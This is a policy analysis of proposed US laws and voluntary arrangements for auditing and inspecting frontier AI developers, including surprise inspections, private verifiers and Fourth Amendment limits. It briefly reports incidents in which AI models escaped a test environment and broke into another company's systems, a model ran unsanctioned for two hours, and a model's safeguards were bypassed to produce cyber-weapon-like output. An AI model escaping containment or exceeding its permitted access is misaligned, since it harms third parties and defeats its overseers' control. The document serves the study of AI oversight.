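### Bills and promises

The next table covers the main federal proposals and two voluntary arrangements. None of the bills was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who checks? | What triggers a check? | Notice | Access | If the company refuses |
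|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Yearly audits, reports at least every six months, and extra assessments on government orders | No minimum, but no right to surprise either | "Timely" access to records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order |
| **MONITOR Act** | Private verifiers | The company wants to release an advanced model | The company knows, because it needs approval | The model awaiting approval | No approval, so no release |
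| **SAFE AI Act draft** | Government evaluators inside the company | The company wants to use or release a model | Evaluators are already there | The model, before anyone deploys it | Civil penalties, and the government can block release |
| **White House accord** | Outside auditors | A deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring them | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | No legal penalty |
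| **Amodei's offer** | Independent evaluators inside Anthropic | None needed | Evaluators are already there | Similar to an employee's | The company can withdraw the offer |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills and mentions no random or unannounced checks in any of them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, has two layers of checks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and the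 company's other precautions are good enough. It would look at the models staff use internally as well as those on sale.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes these verifiers as having access "at any time", but the bill itself provides only for "timely access upon request". If a verifier arrived unannounced on Monday and asked for a list of who has permission to copy the weights, the company could produce it on Tuesday and argue that this was timely. Staff would have had a day to change the list.

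The bill also lets a company restrict how its yearly auditor takes notes, copies documents or removes them from the premises. Companies have good security reasons to do this, but an auditor who can't keep a copy of a log, or at least its fingerprint, can't check later whether someone has rewritten it.

Under the bill, a new under secretary for AI security at the Department of Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time. The permitted reasons include repeating an earlier assessment to check its findings. The under secretary could presumably choose which assessments to repeat at random, but the bill doesn't require this. The order would go to the company or its verifier, not to a government inspector who could arrive unannounced.

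The under secretary would also write the minimum requirements for assessments. A rule requiring one unannounced visit a year, with 15 minutes to produce the permission list, might fit within that power. Putting the requirement in the Act would be safer, because a later official could repeal the rule and a company could challenge it in court.

A developer that refused its verifier access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer big enough to need a verifier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $9 million a day. A single violation lasting 30 days would therefore cost it up to $30 million, only about 11 percent of what it spends on AI in that time. A company might accept that penalty to finish a secret training run before anyone saw it. The attorney general could also ask a court to order access, which would probably worry the company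 more.

The government would have much greater powers once it believed disaster was close. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", initially for up to 45 days on the basis of a preliminary finding. Defying the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the secretary would have no inspectors with a right to enter the building and collect evidence for such a finding. Officials would depend heavily on what the verifier had thought to examine, although they could demand its full report and the materials behind it.

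Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had published a summary but not the full text. The main change it describes is that stronger state laws would survive. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own audit and reporting duties on developers. Under the revision, a state could add surprise inspections even if Congress didn't. Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

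### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the checking.

A licensing requirement solves the problem of refusal, since a company that won't cooperate can't sell its product. It does less to prevent concealment, because the company decides when to ask for approval and can hide problems first, much as Georgia's candidates could choose the date of their drug test. A check that happens only before release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model that the company is already using internally.

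### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would address both weaknesses. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight of AI research.

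An evaluator who visits twice a year would struggle to enforce a limit on growth, because a 30-day training run could easily fall between visits. An evaluator who works on site, like a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, could check the list of running jobs any day.

Basing an AI evaluator at a company works only if she is as free to look around as a nuclear inspector. If she could test only the models that the company handed over, she would just be testing products on site. Congress would have to specify her right to see logs, watch a halt drill or visit a data centre, and decide whether she could do so without notice.

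The draft's supporters mainly argue that AI companies need independent oversight. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs says that no industry gets to police itself, and points out that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy, the only Republican among the sponsors, wants "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

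Hashim and colleagues criticize the bill mainly for its timetable. The government would get its emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, evaluators might not begin work until the second half of 2028.

These bills also do not yet have the political support they need. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and prefers voluntary commitments. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

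### What companies have promised

The White House reached an agreement with the industry on AI safety principles in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump described it as "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it in court. The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A company could meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

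Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* explains that the government already had a voluntary system for vetting advanced models, which Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. But companies may feel pressure to cooperate. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that same month. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House may let auditors in even if no law requires it. This gives officials the arbitrary power that a published rule is supposed to prevent, because neither the company nor the public can tell what would satisfy them.

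Hatheway (2026) criticised the vetting plan in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, before Trump signed the order. She argued that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight and that a working group designed with the companies under review isn't independent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On paper this goes further than the FRONTIER Act, because an employee doesn't have to file a request and wait for a "timely" reply. An evaluator with a staff login could check the permission list at any time without anyone knowing in advance.

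The outside reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier were much shorter and more limited. They show that companies can admit outsiders without disaster, but not that a company would keep a critical evaluator on site for years or let her publish damaging findings the week before a major release.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions, but wants a law that requires them everywhere. He told a conference in October that competition makes voluntary safeguards hard to sustain, since a careful company risks falling behind a careless one. That seems right, and it gives careful companies a reason to want the law too.

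Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of one of the listed disasters would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model.

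Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency powers. He preferred its provisions on auditors, who would work on an ongoing basis and have better access to information, but he thought the access clause raised constitutional problems. thezvi's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, which quotes Bullock, objects that the draft would override important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement.

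### When the company pays the auditor

Illinois's law, the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the White House accord all rely on auditors or verifiers whom the companies hire. Economists have tested how such a system works and how to improve it.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Normally each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

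Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making up numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

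The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. It also took place in a market where audits were cheap and cheating was common, and a well-known AI evaluation group has more reputation to lose than those auditors did. But an auditor of a data centre has the same conflict of interest as an auditor of a dye factory, because either could lose the client by reporting bad news.

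The FRONTIER Act would bar developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the findings, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. Verifiers would have to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften them first. But the developer would still choose its auditor and verifier, and could choose different ones next time, so they could still hope to win repeat business with favorable findings.

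The power to repeat an assessment could serve the same purpose as the second measurements in Gujarat. With roughly five frontier developers, each needing a report every six months, verifiers would produce about ten reports a year. If the government picked three at random and had those assessments repeated, verifiers would know that each report had a 30 percent chance of being checked. The repeat assessment would prove very little unless a different verifier did it.

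Repeating an AI assessment is harder than repeating a smoke measurement because two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Repeat checks would work best on a report's factual claims, such as whether the company logged an alert or stopped a job in the time it claimed.

### Private verifiers or public inspectors

Supporters of private verification think a government agency would be too slow. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the idea, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It wants verifiers to compete, improve their methods, and lose their licences if their work proves unreliable. A private firm can also pay more than a government agency, which matters when so few people can read a training log.

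Fathom says these verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. Under the July bill, they would be held accountable almost entirely by the threat of losing their licence. The bill would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. A careless verifier would therefore owe the victims nothing, though few firms might take the work without some protection.

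Competition could also lower standards. Verifiers would compete for the approval of the developers who hire them, and a developer may prefer the least probing verifier. Gujarat's private auditors also worked in a competitive market.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an industry of private assessors would have to be built from scratch. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier labs to cover. It also warns that the strength of a government review requirement depends on the agency's capacity to keep up with every new model.

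The small number of companies is a good argument for public inspectors. OSHA can't visit 8 million workplaces, but a government with a staff of 20 could place four people at each of five AI developers. It could also hire private specialists for difficult tests, as long as it chose them, paid them and decided when they would arrive.

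## Whether US courts would uphold surprise inspections of AI developers

A federal inspector who enters an AI company's offices without permission is conducting a search, which the Fourth Amendment limits as it limits mine inspections. No US court has ruled on such a search, so any forecast has to rely on cases about inspections of mines, gun dealers, junkyards and hotels.

As AI is regulated today, US courts would probably strike down a law that let federal inspectors enter any frontier AI developer's offices and data centres on random days, without notice or a warrant. They would probably uphold a law that required a warrant but kept it secret until the inspectors arrived.

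### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

Courts would uphold inspections without a warrant or precompliance review only if frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. The government's best argument that it is one is that frontier AI is dangerous. In *Los Angeles v. Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority distinguished hotels from the closely regulated industries of liquor, guns, mines and junkyards partly because hotels "are not intrinsically dangerous". An AI model that can break into another company's computers seems more dangerous than a hotel or a junkyard.

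The AI industry's short history weakens the government's case but does not necessarily defeat it. When police searched Joseph Burger's junkyard in 1982, New York's law on vehicle dismantlers was nine years old and had authorized inspections for three years. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the search, treating the yards as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York City had regulated for at least 140 years. Frontier AI is not a branch of any trade with such a history, so the government would have to rely on the Court's remark that a new industry as dangerous as nuclear power could still qualify for warrantless inspections.

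The developer would reply that it is barely regulated. Three states have frontier AI laws, but none requires a licence or lets officials enter a developer's premises. Los Angeles hotels faced more rules, including one to change the sheets between guests, and the Supreme Court still didn't consider them closely regulated.

To fix this, Congress would need to give inspectors rules to enforce, such as licences for the largest training runs, containment standards and a duty to keep safety cases. It couldn't just create an inspection power and call the industry closely regulated because of it. The majority in *Patel* remarked that Los Angeles "wisely" hadn't tried that argument. Congress should also apply the rules only to frontier developers, because a law that covered every company that writes software would look like the workplace law in *Barlow's*.

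The Court's list of only four closely regulated industries is a weaker objection to surprise inspections than it sounds. Justice Scalia pointed out in his dissent that over the same period the Court had found only one industry that was *not* closely regulated, so the count mostly reflects which cases the justices chose to hear. But he also thought the test was what people expect when they enter a business, not how dangerous the business is. That test would help today's developers challenge inspections, because most of them started before anyone proposed inspecting them.

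Frontier AI probably isn't closely regulated now, but it probably would be if Congress passed a licensing law with detailed safety rules. The developer's lawyers could then challenge the inspections under the three *Burger* conditions.

### A record of danger

The first condition is a substantial government interest, which the government should easily be able to show. It would need more than the hypothetical danger Georgia relied on in *Chandler*, but it wouldn't have to point to a past disaster. The Customs Service won most of *Von Raab* without citing one case of harm from drug use.

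OpenAI has reported two recent incidents. In one, its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the other, a different model reached an outside chatbot during training and ran for more than two hours before someone shut it down.

The government could also cite the industry's own statements about the danger. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge halt a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, CNA reported. Anthropic's chief executive warned in September that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within a year, according to the same report. These statements would make it hard for Anthropic to argue in court that the danger is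 imaginary.

The record remains thinner than the one for railways, where regulators could cite 25 deaths. The OpenAI incidents also provide little evidence about biological weapons, so they would better support a law aimed at break-ins and containment failures.

Outsiders can't tell how many incidents a company has missed or kept quiet. This weakens the argument a developer might make that no inspector is needed because OpenAI found and disclosed these incidents itself. METR found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic let a METR researcher in.

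### Why the government would struggle to avoid warrants

The law is most likely to fail the second condition, that warrantless inspections be necessary. A government could argue that they are, because most of the evidence at an AI developer is in records that staff could change. Los Angeles made the same argument about hotel registers, and the Court rejected it because it would apply equally to any record-keeping rule. A developer that sent the regulator a cryptographic hash of its logs every night would have an even stronger case than the hotels did, because the regulator could detect later changes.

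The government would do better to rely on facts that staff can change in minutes, such as who is on duty for a halt drill. But inspectors could still arrive unannounced if they got an *ex parte* warrant first.

The remaining issue is the burden of applying for warrants. In *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court didn't expect warrants to seriously burden even an agency that inspects workplaces across the whole economy. If AI inspectors visited five frontier developers four times a year each, they would need 20 warrants a year, while mine inspectors would need nearly 20,000. Congress could declare that warrants would hamper AI inspections, and judges might defer to it as they did for mines, but it is hard to see what evidence Congress would have.

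### What the law would have to specify

The third condition is an adequate substitute for a warrant. In the mine case, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the "certainty and regularity" of the inspections. The table gives suggested wording for an AI law, none of which a court has approved.

| Subject | Risky wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | "At any reasonable time" | Every developer has a one in 13 chance of a visit each week, with at least one visit every 18 months and no more than eight a year |
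| **Place** | "Any premises the developer uses" | Offices where staff build or run frontier models, and rooms that hold the developer's chips, but no homes |
| **Scope** | "Anything relevant to safety" | Permission lists, running jobs, safety cases, test logs, alerts, incident reports and one halt drill |
| **Use of evidence** | No limit | Enforcing the safety law and punishing obstruction; prosecutors need their own warrant for anything else |

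The gun law that the Court upheld in 1972 allowed inspections "at all reasonable times". But in *Patel* the majority faulted the hotel rule for setting no standard for how often inspections could occur, so Congress would be unwise to copy the gun law.

A one-in-13 chance of a visit each week gives an average of four visits a year, the minimum for an underground mine. Staff could almost never be sure that the year's visits were over, because a developer would reach the cap of eight in only about one year in 23. They could rarely use the 18-month guarantee to predict a visit either, since the draw would leave a developer unvisited for that long only about one time in 500.

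A judge might still object that a set probability of inspection isn't a schedule, given the warning in *Dewey* about inspections too random or infrequent for an owner to expect. But a developer that is inspected four times in a typical year would probably struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect inspections.

New York allowed junkyard inspections only during business hours. AI developers run research jobs all night, so an AI inspection law should allow visits whenever those jobs are running. It should exclude staff's personal messages, plans for new products and model weights from inspection.

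The limit on evidence goes further than the Constitution seems to require, because the majority in *Burger* let inspectors use evidence of other crimes. But it would make the law easier to defend in court. Suspicionless searches need a main purpose other than ordinary crime control, and in *Patel* the Court only assumed that the hotel checks had one. A court would find it much easier to believe that inspections are about safety if prosecutors couldn't use them to look for tax fraud.

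### Secret warrants under a published plan

Congress could avoid most of this risk by requiring warrants and keeping them secret until the visit. The design might work like this:

1. The regulator publishes a plan that lists the developers it covers, the weekly odds and what inspectors may examine.
2. A computer draws the year's dates. The regulator publishes a fingerprint of the list but keeps the list sealed. Each Friday the computer shows a few officials the next week's visits.
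3. A government lawyer takes the plan and that week's result to a judge, without telling the company. The judge checks that the visit follows the plan and signs a warrant listing the places and records.
4. Inspectors hand over the warrant at the door. The company can call its lawyer, but it still has to produce the permission and job lists within 15 minutes.
5. If the company objects to a file, inspectors seal a copy until the judge rules.
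6. At the end of the year, the regulator publishes the list of dates, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

The Act has to say explicitly that the government may apply for these warrants without notice (*ex parte*), because courts ruled against OSHA when its own rules were unclear on this. The Supreme Court accepted in *Barlow's* that surprise inspections might need *ex parte* warrants, but six months later a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled that OSHA's regulation didn't authorise it to seek them, and barred it from doing so (OSHA, 1980). In 1984 an appeals court threw out the warrant for an inspection of a steel foundry in Marshall, Texas, on the same ground, according to OSHRC's *Smith Steel Casting Company*.

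OSHA eventually solved the problem. By 1985 it normally sought warrants *ex parte*, without notifying the employer, according to a case that year before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' appeals. The employer in that case said OSHA had misled the judge who issued the warrant, and the commission's chairman agreed to consider excluding the evidence (OSHRC, 1985). An AI developer would need the same remedy, since it can't correct a false statement at a hearing it doesn't know about.

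An agency couldn't easily introduce surprise inspections of AI developers under existing law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that courts would expect Congress to give an agency clear authority before the agency regulates AI this heavily.

The next table compares secret warrants with the alternatives. The legal risks are judgements, not holdings.

| Route | Delay at the door | If the company refuses | Legal risk |
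|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry without a warrant** | None | Inspectors go to court while staff have time to change things | High now, moderate after a licensing law |
| **Secret warrant** | None, because the paperwork comes first | The company is defying a judge | Low, if the Act is explicit |
| **Licence condition** | None | The regulator can suspend the licence | Moderate |
| **Contract** | Whatever the contract allows | The government can end the contract | Low, if the company consented freely |

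Entering with a secret warrant is as fast as entering without a warrant when the company cooperates, and it works better when the company doesn't. The main drawbacks are that the warrant takes a few hours of a lawyer's time and that there is a small risk of someone at the court leaking the inspection date.

The Kansas kennel case showed that a licence doesn't make an unreasonable search reasonable, so a licence condition can't replace a warrant. A licence is more useful as something the government can revoke if a developer refuses an inspection, because a developer might pay a fine to hide something but would rarely give up the right to train models.

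Contracts would allow surprise inspections of companies that sell to the government and agree to the inspections in advance. A developer with no government customers could decline to agree. A court might also doubt that a company consented freely if it had reason to fear how officials would respond to a refusal.

### Trade secrets

AI companies would object that inspectors could expose their trade secrets. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright and patents cover little of what makes a model good. Trade secret law is often a developer's only protection, and that protection ends once the secret is public.

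The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their data to register a pesticide. If a company submitted data while the law promised to keep it secret, the agency couldn't use that data to approve rival products without compensating the company.

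According to Musser, only one court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The Massachusetts statute required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was unconstitutional. In December 2025, xAI made a similar argument against a California law that requires AI developers to publish a general description of their training data. In March, a judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that publishing such general facts would threaten any secret. xAI's appeal was still pending in June.

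An inspection should be easier to defend than either law, because an inspector can look at a list of jobs without publishing it. If a job fails to stop, the public needs to know that but does not need to know what the job was computing. Congress should therefore forbid inspectors from revealing secrets, including to rivals.

Musser suggests that regulators avoid promising secrecy so that they are freer to publish information later. This seems a mistake for inspections, since a developer that expects its secrets to get out will resist them. Musser's better suggestion is to give developers a way to claim compensation for leaked secrets, similar to the system the Court approved in *Monsanto*, in which companies first took their claims to arbitration. A judge would then have less reason to strike down the whole inspection law.

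### Customers' data

A developer's computers also hold its customers' conversations, and those customers have their own privacy rights. For a long time, these rights gave customers little protection when a regulator sought their records from the company. Hans (2018) complained in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* that only the business could object, even when the records were about its customers.

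The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) changed this for phone location data, which the Court compared to emails and documents on Google's servers. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) interprets the decision as a two-part test that considers how sensitive the data is and whether the customer shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it.

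Conversations with a chatbot can be as revealing as a diary. Customers want the model to read them, but probably not the company's staff, and *Chatrie* didn't settle which of these preferences matters. Inspectors can mostly avoid the question by examining only the company's internal work.

If inspectors do need a customer's record, the company should first remove the name, not just replace it with a fingerprint. In 2014 New York released taxi records in which it had tried to disguise the cab and driver numbers with fingerprints. Hans recounts that a computer scientist recovered the numbers, which were short enough that someone could fingerprint every possible number and compare the results. A graduate student then used photographs of celebrities and their cabs to trace their journeys.

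Rented computers raise a harder legal problem. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their work so that the cloud company can't read it. Lu argues that if the government made the company build a way in, this could violate both the customers' privacy and the company's freedom of speech. Requiring the company to report how much computing power a customer used would probably be lawful.

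An inspector can avoid that dispute by asking each company only for what it already has. The AI developer has the keys to its own files and can open them, while the cloud company can supply usage and billing records.

### Speech

The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to other AI rules than to inspections. Mark and Scher think it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They discuss the case of Bernstein, a researcher who challenged a licensing rule that covered his encryption program. The appeals court did not accept that object code is speech, because object code instructs a machine and not people. Weights resemble object code in that respect.

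Mark and Scher expect that the government could require approval before a company releases a model, if the procedure were fair. They think a rule that classified AI research as secret would be presumptively unconstitutional. An inspection doesn't stop anyone from publishing, so it should be easier to defend than either rule.

A law that makes companies write things could still raise a free speech problem. Lu accepts that the government can usually require companies to disclose facts, such as how long a training run lasted, but sees more of a problem with requiring subjective assessments. A safety case is partly such an assessment. That objection applies to the duty to write a safety case, though, not to an inspector reading it. The government could also point out that a drug company has to argue that its product is safe before selling it.

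### Private auditors

Congress probably couldn't avoid the Fourth Amendment by sending private auditors if the law required them to search, even though the amendment restrains only the government.

Appeals courts use different tests for when a private search counts as the government's. According to Lu, some courts focus on whether the searcher meant to help the government, while others accept government compulsion as enough. In one case, Google scanned files for images of child abuse. Federal law required it to report any it found but didn't require it to look for them, so the court treated the search as private.

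The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to inspect the developer and report to the government, and a developer that refused the verifier entry could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Under the reasoning in *Skinner*, which involved railroads testing their crews under federal rules, the verifier would probably count as acting for the government. Illinois's auditors might too, although a company that chooses its auditor and agrees on the dates would have a much weaker objection.

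If Congress wants private verifiers to make surprise visits, it should therefore give them the same warrants and limits as public inspectors. A review that a company commissions voluntarily would normally count as a private search, not a government one. But if officials later searched records that the reviewers hadn't opened, that could count as a new government search.

### Political misuse

A government could use surprise inspections to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic had some reason to worry about this in June 2026.

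*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on the evening of 12 June. The letter ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so within hours it took both models offline for everyone.

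This was an export-control order, not an inspection, but it shows how much one official letter can do. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, defended it as a last resort. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the legal case that export controls have always covered intangible technology. The method wasn't new either; Just Security noted that Commerce had sent such letters to chip companies fairly regularly.

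Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

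Other critics focused on the law. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that companies could not have planned for an order no one could have foreseen. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners from every country. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), found some factual basis for the fear of foreign spies but no precedent for a worldwide ban.

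The politics made this look worse. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. However, OpenAI also limited the release of a new model that month at the government's request, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Commerce lifted the last controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

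The danger may have been real even if the process was bad. Outsiders couldn't tell, because the two sides disagreed about whether the flaw was as serious as Sacks said, and no neutral person had checked. An inspector with a right to test the model might have settled the question in a day or two.

That inspector would need limits that the June order lacked:

- **A judge for visits outside the draw.** Officials who want to inspect one particular company should have to show a judge written evidence about it.
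- **The same test for rivals.** If inspectors find a dangerous flaw in one company's model, they should promptly test comparable models for it. This would have answered Anthropic's claim that others had the same weakness.
- **No power to halt.** Inspectors should report what they find and leave any shutdown to a judge, as Anthropic's draft bill would.
- **A wall around the notes.** Agencies that buy from the company, or are fighting it in court, shouldn't get to read them.
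- **A quick appeal.** A ruling after three weeks would have come too late in June.

If Congress limits the inspectors but not officials' power to send letters under export law, an official with a grudge will send another letter instead.
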